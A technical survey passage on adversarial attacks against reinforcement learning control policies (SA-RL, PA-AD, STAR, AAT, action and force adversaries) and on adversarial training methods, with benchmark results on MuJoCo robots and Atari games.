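An adversary that minimizes Q makes the robot stop, so the return is 0. An adversary that plans lets the robot collect 0.5 and then makes it fall. In the notation of the Bellman equation, the first adversary minimizes R + γV(s′), whereas finding the worst case requires minimizing R + γW(s′).

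*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls attacks of the first kind myopic. It sorts the existing rule-based attacks into four types and proves that each can miss the strongest adversary.

Some early attacks planned ahead. Besides timing their perturbations, Lin and colleagues used a generative model to plan a series of perturbations that lures the agent to a chosen state. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* mentions a two-step method from 2019 that relies on a learned model of the dynamics. These plans depend on accurate predictions, and prediction errors accumulate over a long episode. An attacker can use reinforcement learning to plan without a model.

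### SA-RL: training an adversary by reinforcement learning

Because a fixed policy is part of the adversary's environment, the adversary has an ordinary Markov decision process of its own to solve. Its action in state s is the observation ŝ it chooses from B(s), and the probability of moving from s to s′ is

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

The adversary's reward is minus the policy's. Several actions may lead from s to s′ with different rewards, so the formal definition averages over them, giving each action a weight proportional to its probability of having produced the move:

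R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = − [ Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′) ] / p̂(s′ | s, ŝ)

It is easy to check that this process has the right solution. Let V̂ be the adversary's best achievable value. In an ordinary Markov decision process it satisfies

V̂(s) = max over ŝ in B(s) of Σₛ′ p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) [ R̂(s, ŝ, s′) + γV̂(s′) ]

Multiplying R̂ by p̂ cancels the denominator. Substituting V̂ = −W then turns the maximum into the negative of a minimum, which gives the worst-case Bellman equation for W. An optimal policy for the adversary's process is therefore a strongest adversary, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for one.

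Zhang and colleagues turned this into a practical attack in 2021, which later papers call SA-RL. The weights of the policy under attack stay fixed, and the adversary is a separate neural network. Training runs as follows:

1. The adversary's network receives the true state s and draws a perturbation Δ from its output distribution.
2. The program adds Δ to s and clips the sum to the perturbation set, which gives ŝ.
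3. The policy receives ŝ and draws an action a from π(a | ŝ).
4. The environment returns a reward r and the next state s′.
5. The program stores (s, Δ, −r, s′) as one training example for the adversary.
6. After a full batch of examples, PPO updates the adversary's network, and the cycle starts again from step 1.

The adversary outputs a change to the observation rather than a whole new one because B(s) is a small region around s. In the experiments, its network was the same small size as the policy's, with two hidden layers of 64 units. Zhang and colleagues also gave the adversary a recurrent network when the policy had one, which provides memory.

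SA-RL needs to run the policy many times and record the rewards, but it doesn't need the policy's gradients or weights. The 2021 paper puts quotation marks around "optimal" when it describes the attack. The strongest adversary is the solution to the process that SA-RL sets out to solve, but a neural network trained with PPO for a limited time only approximates that solution.

### PA-AD: choosing the harmful action first

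SA-RL becomes less practical as observations get larger. On Atari, the adversary would have to choose 28,224 numbers at every step, with a single reward as the only feedback on all of them. Russo and Proutiere avoided this problem in 2021 by first compressing the screen into a few features, but their method requires someone to know which features matter.

The solution of Sun and colleagues starts from the fact that a false observation does harm only by changing the policy's action. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so there are far fewer harmful changes to the action than harmful changes to the screen. Their attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), splits the work between two components. The "director" is a network that learns by reinforcement learning which change of action to aim for. The "actor" is an optimization procedure that uses gradients through the policy to find an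 observation that produces this change. (The actor has nothing to do with the policy under attack, although reinforcement learning papers often use the same word for a policy network.)

The details depend on the type of policy. A DQN policy is deterministic, so the director simply names a target action â. The actor then solves

max over ŝ in B(s) of [ score of â at ŝ − highest score of any other action at ŝ ]

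which is the same problem as making an image classifier output a chosen wrong label, and PGD-style methods handle it well.

If the policy is stochastic, the director outputs a direction d in the space of action probabilities, for example "less of action 1, more of action 3". The entries of d sum to zero because probabilities must sum to 1. The actor then searches B(s) for the observation that moves the action distribution as far as possible in exactly that direction. For continuous torques, the director outputs a target torque vector, and the actor searches for the observation that brings the policy's output closest to it.

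The director only has to learn which direction to push, because the adversary can always push to the limit of its budget. For given values W(s′), the quantity to minimize in the worst-case Bellman equation is an average over actions weighted by their probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities. If a small move in direction d lowers it, a larger move in the same direction lowers it more. Sun and colleagues prove that some strongest adversary lies on the outer boundary of what the budget allows, and that an optimal director combined with an exact actor is a strongest adversary.

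At each step the director receives the true state and proposes a direction or target, the actor computes ŝ, and the policy acts on ŝ. The director then receives the negative of the policy's reward and updates its network as in SA-RL. The director still takes the whole screen as input, which convolutional networks handle routinely, but it only has to learn a choice among 18 actions by trial and error, because the actor uses gradients to compute the 28,224 pixel values.

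Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs the policy's weights, but a developer who wants to test the policy or train it against the attack will have them. The optimality proof for PA-AD assumes that the actor solves its problem exactly, but in practice the actor only approximates the solution with gradient steps.

### How the attacks compared in 2021

The table below gives mean returns over 50 episodes for unprotected PPO policies. The PA-AD column comes from Sun and colleagues, who used the same test settings as Zhang and colleagues (2021), the source of the other columns.

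| Task | ε | Clean | Random noise | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 1464 | 1410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 3424 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | 5761 | 1836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | 4934 | 1759 | 268 | −872 | −2580 |

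These older results show what planning adds to an attack. On Ant, Robust Sarsa lowers the return from 5687 to 268 by making the robot nearly stop. SA-RL lowers it to −872 by making the robot walk the wrong way, which loses reward at every step. An attack designed only to spoil the current action isn't optimized to produce a steady backward gait.

SA-RL also did well for an attack without access to the policy's weights. The 2019 snooping attack of Inkawhich and colleagues, which also works without them, trains an imitation of the policy on recorded observations and actions, computes perturbations against the imitation and applies them to the original. With 100 recorded episodes, the snooping attack reduced the Ant policy's reward to 3668.

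PA-AD is the strongest attack on three of the four robots. Its advantage is largest on Ant, where its adversary chooses 8 numbers instead of 111. SA-RL is stronger on HalfCheetah, which has 17 readings and 6 torques. The number of readings cannot fully explain these results, because PA-AD is also clearly stronger on Hopper, which has only 11.

A learned adversary can also do worse than a simpler attack. Against a recurrent PPO policy on Walker2d, Robust Sarsa lowered the reward to 1259, while SA-RL lowered it only to 1523, although SA-RL has the better objective. The Robust Sarsa figure is the lowest from 30 critics, and the SA-RL figure is the lowest from 100 to 200 adversaries trained with different settings. Training an adversary is as unreliable as training any other policy, and robustness tests need to account for this sensitivity to training settings.

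On Atari the difference between the two learned adversaries was much greater. Sun and colleagues trained both for the same number of steps and averaged the scores over 1000 episodes. Four of their results for DQN policies are typical:

| Game | ε | Clean | FGSM | SA-RL | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
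| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |

SA-RL lowered scores about as much as random noise did. It had not learned a useful attack in the time PA-AD needed, though this doesn't rule out that it could work on images. PA-AD produced the lowest score in all 13 combinations of game and policy that Sun and colleagues tried, sometimes by a small margin. In Seaquest, it left a DQN policy with 2304 points, while a version of FGSM with momentum left it with 2337. The budgets were extremely small. In Pong, a budget of ε = 0.0002, about a twentieth of one shade of brightness, was enough to turn a perfect score into the worst possible one.

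### Attacks since 2024

Recent attacks change the adversary's objective, its access or the way it distributes its budget.

An adversary may want the agent to behave in a particular way rather than to earn a low return. It might want a delivery robot to detour past a certain door while still completing its deliveries. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes an attack that manipulates observations to make the agent follow a policy the adversary has chosen. This amounts to replacing the reward −r in the adversary's decision process with a reward for matching the target policy's actions. The derivation of SA-RL uses the reward −r only in its last step, so the same training loop applies. Attacked return is the wrong measure of such an attack, because a successful one may leave the return unchanged.

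Illusory attacks, from 2024, also aim to harm the agent, but they require the sequence of false observations to be consistent with how the environment normally behaves. If a hopper's reported height jumps up and down from one step to the next, that reveals the attack even if every reading is within budget. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, the method trains the adversary end to end by dual ascent, which raises the penalty for violating a constraint until the adversary satisfies it. The resulting attack is harder to detect than SA-RL or PA-AD but may do less damage. Diffusion models, which generate images, are also used to make perturbations realistic, as in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

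*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that needs less access than SA-RL, which has to run the policy many times, or the snooping attack, which has to record the policy's outputs. The adversary uses existing recordings of safe behaviour to infer which states the controller is supposed to avoid. One learned model predicts the observation that would follow each action, and another scores how unsafe that observation would be. As in PA-AD, the adversary first chooses the most harmful action, then uses a substitute policy to translate it into a perturbation. The adversary never queries the real controller, so success depends on how closely the substitute resembles it.

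The 2025 study of Aliengo by Zhang and colleagues deals with the distribution of the budget over the readings. In a demonstration with a four-wheeled robot, perturbations of all sensor readings alike caused small detours, and the robot still reached its goal. With the same budget concentrated on the readings for the area in front, it ran into hazards and never arrived. Their attack, STAR (selective state-aware reinforcement adversarial attack), learns where to concentrate:

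ν(s) = ε · M(s) · sign(∇L)

The sign of the gradient sets the direction of each change, as in FGSM. The mask M(s), a network trained by reinforcement learning, sets the size of the change for each reading. During training, the adversary minimizes the sum of the policy's return and a penalty on randomness in the perturbations and in the policy's actions.

On Aliengo, STAR lowered the average reward by 33.9 percent. The best competing attack, a variant of iterated FGSM that randomly transforms the input before computing gradients, lowered it by 28.4 percent. On a second robot, ANYmal, with ε = 0.1, the drops calculated from the raw rewards are 37.4 and 31.5 percent. The paper reports 45.4 and 38.2 percent, apparently because it divides ANYmal's drops in reward by Aliengo's clean reward. The competing attacks were all random noise or gradient attacks on single steps. The results therefore confirm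 that an adversary that learns from long-term reward beats one that does not, but they do not show that STAR is stronger than SA-RL or PA-AD.

The mathematical argument for STAR is weaker than the experiments. The paper derives a necessary and a sufficient condition for a successful attack, and both depend on δ, the sum of the changes in all action probabilities. Probabilities sum to 1 before and after the attack, so δ is always zero. As a result, the necessary condition always holds, and the sufficient condition holds only if the attack changes nothing.

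The 2026 attack by He and colleagues, the advantage-based adversarial transformer (AAT), adds memory. A transformer, a network designed for sequences, receives the recent states, actions and perturbations over several time windows and outputs the next perturbation. It learns from recorded attacks instead of by trial and error. Its training loss rewards perturbations that make the policy take the action the adversary wants and penalizes their size. An advantage A measures how much more damage a perturbation did than was usual in that state, and the method uses it in the form

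Ã = A / (1 + λ|A|)

which stays between −1/λ and 1/λ, so that a few wildly overestimated perturbations cannot dominate. At attack time, the network generates perturbations for the highest advantage it predicts.

He and colleagues tested the attack on Breakout with full access to four policies:

| Policy | Clean | FGSM | PA-AD | TSGE | AAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 356 | 34.3 | 46.4 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
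| A3C | 385 | 35.5 | 53.9 | 15.3 | 8.2 |
| TRPO | 416 | 34.6 | 48.0 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| PPO | 427 | 40.6 | 65.7 | 34.3 | 6.9 |

TSGE, an earlier attack that uses a separate deceptive policy to generate perturbations, does slightly better than AAT on DQN and worse on the other three. When the attacks had no access to the policy and had to work through a substitute, AAT left the PPO policy with 20.2 points, compared with 48.2 for the next best attack. He and colleagues report that AAT's overall gain over earlier attacks that use future rewards is about 3 percent. In simulated football, gradient attacks typically made players lose control of the ball, while AAT tended to make them pass it to an opponent, which is worse for the team in the long run.

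The comparison with PA-AD should be treated with caution because PA-AD does less damage than FGSM against all four policies in these tests, whereas Sun and colleagues found it stronger than FGSM in all 13 of theirs. He and colleagues limit perturbations by the L₂ norm (the square root of the summed squares) instead of the maximum norm, which may explain part of the reversal. Their PA-AD adversary may also not have been well trained. They did not test SA-RL.

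It is also unclear whether memory explains AAT's success. He and colleagues argue that earlier learned attacks fall short because they ignore past perturbations. But against a fixed policy without memory, an adversary that observes the true state in principle gains nothing by remembering. Memory might still make a good attack easier to learn. Their comparison of multi-window attention with ordinary attention cannot show whether memory helps, since both versions use past information.

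Because AAT learns from recordings, it needs no gradient computation during the attack. It produces a perturbation for Breakout in 2.2 milliseconds, against 8.4 for the multi-step FGSM in the same tests. Its strength depends on the recordings. It reduced a DQN policy's score on Seaquest from 2385 points to 360 after training on episodes in which FGSM had already cut the return by more than 80 percent, but only to 2326 after training on episodes with random perturbations.

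## Perturbing actions and forces, and training against it

A worn gearbox or a gust of wind changes what a robot does without changing what its policy observes. Xu and colleagues list noisy actuators, limited power and actuator failure as reasons the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a policy that recommends medication to a patient who forgets a dose or takes too much. An action adversary represents such disturbances by choosing the most harmful one within its budget.

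The policy still receives the true state, so it can react to the damage at the next step. If a weak motor leaves the hopper's torso leaning forward, the next observation shows the lean. The network's sensitivity to its input also matters less here, because an action budget directly limits the change in torque, whereas a small error in the hopper's readings can swing a torque from one extreme to the other. How much return the robot loses depends mainly on how close its gait brings it to falling.

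### Replacing an action or mixing it

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two models of this threat. In both, a single parameter α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's strength. In the probabilistic action-robust Markov decision process, the adversary's action ā replaces the policy's action a with probability α at each step. In the noisy action-robust Markov decision process, the environment always executes the mixture (1 − α)a + αā.

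Suppose the policy commands a torque of 1, the adversary chooses −1, and α = 0.1. Under the probabilistic model, the motor delivers 1 at an average of nine steps out of ten and −1 at the others. Under the noisy model, it delivers 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 at every step. The average torque is the same, but one full reversal during a landing may topple the hopper, while a steady loss of a fifth of its torque may only slow it down. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic model to a sudden push and the noisy model to a constant force, such as extra weight.

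The probabilistic model always has a deterministic optimal policy. Let Q(s, a) be the expected reward for executing a in state s plus the discounted worst-case value of the next state. The optimal worst-case value then satisfies

V(s) = (1 − α) max over a of Q(s, a) + α min over b of Q(s, b)

The maximum and the minimum are separate because only one player's action takes effect at each step. The adversary's best action in a state does not depend on what the policy would have done there, so the policy gains nothing by being unpredictable. Always taking the action with the largest Q is optimal from every starting state, so the conflict between starting states that false observations can cause does not arise. Tessler and colleagues also show that the probabilistic model is a special case of the robust Markov decision process described earlier.

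In the noisy model, the value of a step is Q(s, (1 − α)a + αb), and the adversary's best b depends on a. Tessler and colleagues use a one-state example to prove that randomness can help. Actions range from −1 to 1, and the reward is the square of the executed action. With α = 0.1, the best deterministic choices are a = 1 and a = −1. Against a = 1, the adversary chooses −1, so the environment executes 0.8 and the reward is 0.64.

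Now let the policy choose 1 or −1 by a fair coin flip. The expected reward is

½(0.9 + 0.1b)² + ½(−0.9 + 0.1b)² = 0.81 + 0.01b²

The adversary's best choice is b = 0, which leaves the policy with 0.81. No policy can guarantee more, because an adversary that always plays 0 limits every policy to at most 0.81. If α exceeds 0.5, the adversary can cancel any fixed action, so every deterministic policy earns 0, while the coin flip still earns (1 − α)². These results assume that the adversary knows the policy's probabilities but not the action it has just drawn. Randomizing would not help against an adversary that could react to the drawn action.

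### Alternating policy iteration

For the probabilistic model with a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, Tessler and colleagues give a procedure that finds the optimal policy:

1. Start with any adversary.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and compute the best policy against it. This is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adversary's occasional actions are part of the environment.
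3. Compute the value V(s) that results when this policy and this adversary meet.
4. In every state, switch the adversary to the action that minimizes the expected R + γV(s′).
5. Return to step 2 until the values stop changing.

Each round multiplies the distance between the values and the optimum by at most γ. A softer version moves the adversary a fraction η of the way towards the new actions in step 4, which changes this factor to 1 − η + γη. At γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1 the factor is 0.999, so the guaranteed convergence is about ten times slower. Tessler and colleagues expect the softer version to be less sensitive to errors in the estimated values, though they did not prove it.

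Step 4 is easy only because each player's best choice doesn't depend on the other's. In the noisy model, it would require solving a small game in every state, with randomized strategies for both players.

Liu, Liu and colleagues removed the need to know the transition probabilities. Their algorithm trains in a simulator, executes a planned adversarial action with probability α, and estimates rewards and transitions from the results. It also maintains upper and lower estimates that, with high probability, bracket both the best possible worst-case return and the current policy's worst-case return. The gap between the estimates indicates how much the policy could still improve.

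With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm comes within x of the best worst-case return after a number of episodes of order

SAH³ / x²

This formula omits constants and logarithmic factors and holds for x up to H/S. For 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and x = 1, it gives 320,000. The known lower bound for learning without any adversary has the same form, so preparing for this adversary does not increase the order of magnitude of data needed. General algorithms for two-player games need A or H² times as much data. But the formula grows with the number of states, so it is useless for a hopper with continuous readings.

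### Training with neural networks

For continuous control, Tessler and colleagues adapted deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method that improves a deterministic policy by following the gradient of a learned Q. They trained a policy network and an adversary network with a shared critic, which estimated Q for the two acting together. They updated the policy to raise Q and the adversary to lower it, usually with several policy updates for each adversary update. The convergence proof no longer applies, because the networks only approximate the best responses. For the noisy model, a deterministic policy network may also be unable to represent the best policy.

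They tuned the settings on Hopper, trying five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, and used the same settings on other MuJoCo tasks. The probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. Small changes in the noisy version's settings could alter its results drastically. On most tasks, both versions did better than ordinary DDPG when the robot's mass changed or when random actions sometimes replaced the chosen ones. They also did better without any disturbance.

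That last result is surprising, since a policy trained for the worst case should give up some clean return. Exploration may explain part of it. The probabilistic version beat the baseline on Hopper even without the random noise that DDPG normally adds to its actions, presumably because the adversary's interventions took the robot to states it would not otherwise have visited. When Tessler and colleagues collected the training data without those interventions, the probabilistic version lost its advantage, while the noisy version kept most of its own.

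The probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training on InvertedPendulum, where the policy must balance a pole, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the policy to learn the task. Giving the adversary more updates than the policy also lowered performance on Hopper, although the theory for the probabilistic model predicts no difference. The tests used changed masses and random actions, so they did not measure the worst case that the method optimizes.

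The right α remained a matter of trial and error. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, found that training with α = 0.2 in the noisy model lowered the clean return markedly on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but in most tasks helped the policy cope with changed masses. With α = 0.01 the clean return survived and the protection was weaker. Their method therefore adjusts α during training. It starts at 0.1, measures the distance d between the policy's action and the adversary's, and compares it with a running average d̄:

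α ← α + c · sgn(d̄ − d) · σ(|d̄ − d|)

Here c is a step size, and σ is a function that scales the change. The formula raises α when the two actions are closer together than usual, which tends to keep the size of the disturbance steady. The paper's prose describes the opposite, a weaker attack when the actions are close. Either way, the rule uses only distances and doesn't take into account whether the return is falling.

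Liu, Kuang and Wang tested policies on four robots, each under 121 combinations of mass and friction. The adaptive version did better overall than both ordinary training and training with a fixed α, most clearly on Hopper and Walker2d. It also roughly matched the clean return of ordinary training on most tasks.

### Adversaries that apply forces

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced in 2017, the adversary applies outside forces to the robot, for example to the hopper's foot, rather than altering the policy's torques. These forces can push the robot in ways that its own motors cannot. Both players observe the state s. The policy chooses an action a, the adversary chooses a force f, and the environment moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a, f). The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's.

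Training takes place in a simulator:

1. Initialize a policy network and an adversary network.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes with both players acting, and update the policy for a set number of iterations with TRPO, the predecessor of PPO.
3. Hold the policy fixed, run new episodes, and update the adversary for a set number of iterations in the same way.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The point of the forces was to prepare the policy for differences between the simulator and the real world, and simple mechanics explains why this might work. If a torso of mass m gains an extra mass Δm, a horizontal force F gives it an acceleration x″ with (m + Δm)x″ = F. Rearranged, this is

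m x″ = F − Δm x″

The heavier torso moves as the original would under an extra force of −Δm x″. An adversary with a large enough force budget can produce that force, so training against the adversary can prepare the policy for a heavier robot even if it never controls one during training.

Pinto and colleagues trained policies on the standard simulated robots, then tested them without further training after changing the robot's mass or its friction with the ground. RARL policies generally kept more of their return than ordinary TRPO policies. They also depended less on the random seed and often did better even without an adversary. Tessler and colleagues objected that the approach requires control over the simulator and that its alternating training isn't guaranteed to converge.

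Kaiqing Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that alternately training the policy and the adversary can easily produce a policy that makes the system unstable. They studied linear systems with quadratic costs, where the right answer can be computed exactly. Suppose a policy reduces a position error x to 0.9x at each step, and the adversary can add up to 0.2x. Under attack the error can grow by 10% at every step, without limit. The worst-case cost is then infinite, so comparing costs no longer helps to improve the policy. They proved convergence for a modified scheme that starts from a policy already stable under the worst disturbance and finds the best adversary anew for each policy update. In a complicated task, finding such a starting policy may be a large part of the problem.

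Another weakness of a single adversary is that it usually settles on one way of disturbing the robot, so the policy may learn to counter only that. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found that policies trained against one adversary remained highly vulnerable to new ones. They then trained several adversaries from different initializations and drew one at random for each episode. The resulting policies were more robust to new adversaries and to changed dynamics. The results were comparable to those of domain randomization, which varies properties such as mass and friction directly during training. However, the policy still trains only against the strategies that these adversaries find.

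### The action-adversarial Markov decision process

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model closer to the one for observations. In its action-adversarial Markov decision process, the adversary adds a perturbation δ to the policy's action a, and the environment executes a + δ. Each entry of δ can be at most ε in size. Actions run from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.2 lets the adversary shift each torque by up to a tenth of its full range. This limit is the same for every action, while in the noisy model it depends on the action the policy chooses. With α = 0.1, the adversary in the noisy model can lower a torque of 1 by 0.2, but it can shift a torque of 0 by only 0.1 either way.

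Training an adversary network alongside the policy costs extra interaction with the environment. Nie and colleagues avoid this by training a critic, Q_adv, that already assumes the worst future perturbations. It satisfies

Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E[ Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ] ]

where the outer average is over next states s′ and the inner one over the policy's next actions a′. The right-hand side is again a contraction, by an argument like the one for W earlier, and its fixed point gives the return under the strongest action adversary. An ordinary Q would repeat the mistake of the corridor example, since it ignores later perturbations.

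Nie and colleagues run 15 to 20 steps of projected gradient descent on δ to find the minimum. This search is much smaller than the corresponding one for observations because Hopper has only three torques to perturb and the gradient passes through the critic, not the policy network.

They then alternate between improving Q_adv and improving the policy against it. Their proof that this converges to the optimal policy has a gap. One line takes the maximum over actions of the minimum over perturbations, and the next reverses the order as if the result were the same. The results differ in the squared-reward example with ε = 0.2, where the best fixed action guarantees 0.64, but a policy that could choose after the perturbation would always earn at least 1. The proof that Q_adv evaluates a given policy correctly does not depend on this step.

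In practice the policy trains on a weighted combination of two goals, with a weight ω between 0.4 and 0.6 on ordinary performance and the rest on Q_adv. In the PPO version, OA-PPO, the combination

ωA(s, a) + (1 − ω)Q_adv(s, a + δ*)

replaces the usual advantage in PPO's objective, where δ* is the worst perturbation found. The other version, OA-TD3, builds on TD3, a successor to DDPG. Here each goal has its own gradient, g₁ and g₂, and the two can point in opposing directions. If g₁ · g₂ is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of each gradient, for example by replacing g₁ with

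g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

Nie and colleagues tested the policies with random noise, full-size perturbations in random directions, and two attacks that use a critic. Min-Q minimizes an ordinary Q, and Min-OA-Q minimizes a new Q_adv trained for each policy. The perturbation budget was 0.15 on Ant and 0.2 on the other MuJoCo robots reported here, and each result covers at least ten random seeds. Min-Q lowered the return of an ordinary PPO policy for Ant from 2964 without attack to 540, and Min-OA-Q lowered it to −114, so planning ahead helps an adversary that perturbs actions, as it does one that falsifies observations.

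The protected PPO policies did better in every test. On Hopper, OA-PPO raised the clean return from 3180 to 3413 and the return under Min-OA-Q from 1473 to 2575. Under the same attack, the return rose from 1319 to 1936 on Walker2d and from −114 to 523 on Ant. When Nie and colleagues trained with an ordinary Q instead of Q_adv, the Walker2d return under attack rose only to 1415, so most of the gain on that task came from anticipating later perturbations.

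The results for TD3 are less clear. Each cell below gives the clean return and then the return under Min-OA-Q. The "Tessler" column shows whichever of the probabilistic and noisy methods scored higher in each test.

| Robot | TD3 | TD3 with random action noise | Tessler | OA-TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 5330 / 2130 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 3830 / 1064 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
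| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2887 / 778 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 11,167 / 2902 | 1461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3228 |

OA-TD3 has the highest average everywhere, but under Min-OA-Q its error range overlaps with that of the best competing method on all four robots. On Ant, training with random action noise, which requires no adversary, achieves much of OA-TD3's return under attack. The base algorithm also matters, since ordinary PPO kept more return under Min-OA-Q than OA-TD3 did on Hopper and Walker2d.

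The older methods collapsed on Ant and HalfCheetah even without an attack. Poor settings may account for part of the collapse, because Nie and colleagues used the settings that Tessler and colleagues had recommended after tuning on Hopper. On Hopper, the older methods' clean return was close to TD3's. The comparison does not show how well the older methods could do if tuned for each robot.

A Walker2d policy trained with ε = 0.2 also faced Min-OA-Q at other budgets:

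| Test budget ε | TD3 | OA-TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2492 | 4099 |
| 0.2 | 740 | 1172 |
| 0.3 | 359 | 827 |
| 0.4 | 95 | 351 |

OA-TD3 kept 87 percent of its clean return when the adversary had half the budget used in training, but only about a quarter when it had the full budget. A developer who expects disturbances of a certain size may therefore need to train for larger ones. In a separate test on Walker2d, training budgets between 0.20 and 0.25 gave the best results against adversaries with a budget of 0.2, and the higher training budgets in that range helped most against the stronger attacks.

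In a maze task, such training changes the path a policy takes. The policy pushes a ball and receives a reward when it reaches the goal. The TD3 policy takes a path close to the walls, where a small disturbance can cause a collision, while the OA-TD3 policy stays farther away from them. This kind of protection comes from choosing a safer path, so a smoother network that followed the original path would not provide it.

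Training was much slower, mostly because of the search for δ. The same number of steps took 3.05 hours instead of 1.60 for PPO on Walker2d, and 5.41 hours instead of 1.87 for TD3. OA-PPO matched PPO's clean return on Walker2d in fewer steps, which took 1.48 hours. On Ant, matching PPO's return took 2.35 hours, compared with 1.75 for PPO itself.

Nie and colleagues describe how to train a separate adversary by reinforcement learning against a finished policy, as SA-RL does, but their reported tests do not include one. Min-OA-Q depends on its critic's accuracy and on a gradient search, so an adversary that learned from the actual returns might find perturbations that Min-OA-Q misses. The attacked returns in both tables are therefore upper bounds on the policies' worst-case returns.

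## Retraining a policy on attacked observations

An adversary that falsifies observations also falsifies the inputs from which the policy learns, whereas a policy trained against an action adversary still learns from true states. The first attempts to train policies on falsified observations copied a method from image classification and had poor results. Later methods train an adversary alongside the policy.

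### Adversarial training borrowed from image classifiers

To make a classifier robust, a developer computes perturbations that raise the network's loss on a batch of images, then trains it on the perturbed images with their original labels. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after a one-shade change, so its label remains correct. The next batch comes from the same fixed dataset, whatever the network predicted for this one.

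In 2017 Kos and Song, and separately Behzadan and Munir, applied the idea to DQN by attacking some of the frames during training. Behzadan and Munir raised the Pong score under attack from −21 to −5, out of a maximum of 21. Other researchers did the same for simulated robots, attacking the policy while it gathered experience and leaving the learning algorithm unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues tested this approach systematically in 2020 by attacking PPO policies at half or all of the training steps. They used the critic attack that searches for the observation with the lowest V(ŝ). Each cell below gives the clean return, followed by the lowest return under five attacks.

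| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Half the steps attacked | All steps attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 6 / 4 |
| Walker2d | 4620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | −113 / −115 |
| Humanoid | 5271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 141 / 113 |

Even under attack, the retrained policies did worse than the unprotected ones. A return of 6 without an attack means that the hopper never learned to hop and falls almost as soon as an episode starts.

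DQN policies kept more of their clean scores but gained no protection. After training with half the frames attacked, the clean score was 10 instead of 21 in Pong and 25 instead of 34 in Freeway. Under attack, both policies still got the worst possible result, −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway. In BankHeist, the score under attack fell from 56 before this training to 9 after it.

This is partly because a reinforcement learning policy generates its own training data. While a perturbed image causes one wrong prediction in a classifier, a perturbed observation can make an untrained hopper fall, which ends the episode. The next batch then consists mostly of falls. Attacks early in training therefore block exploration, because PPO cannot learn which torques keep a robot hopping if the robot always falls first.

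*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) supports this explanation. Its method can learn from experience gathered by a different policy, so the developer can choose how often the adversary acts during data collection. On HalfCheetah, leaving the adversary out gave a high clean return but poor results under strong attacks. Training on HalfCheetah seldom collapses, presumably because its episodes don't end with a fall, so it was safe to let the adversary act at every step. For Ant, the paper tries starting with a weak adversary and gradually strengthening it.

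The other problem is the choice of adversary. In the 2021 tests, the critic attack on PPO was no stronger than random noise on two of the four robots, so a policy can learn to withstand it and remain defenceless against better attacks. This happened when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment for their 2021 paper. Critic-based training did not ruin the policies this time, and the hopper kept a clean return of 2755. But the strongest attack reduced its return to 291, compared with 636 for ordinary PPO. The collapse in the 2020 experiment therefore seems to depend on implementation details, while the lack of protection appeared in both papers.

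Simple adversarial training sometimes helps. In BankHeist, Sun and colleagues trained a policy with A2C, a relative of A3C, while an FGSM-type adversary attacked it. With ε = 1/255, the score under PA-AD rose from 436 to 704, but the clean score fell from 1228 to 948, and the score under the attack used in training did not improve.

### Alternating training with a learned adversary

The 2021 paper replaces the weak adversary with the learned adversary SA-RL. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) runs as follows:

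1. Initialize a policy and an adversary, each with its own value network.
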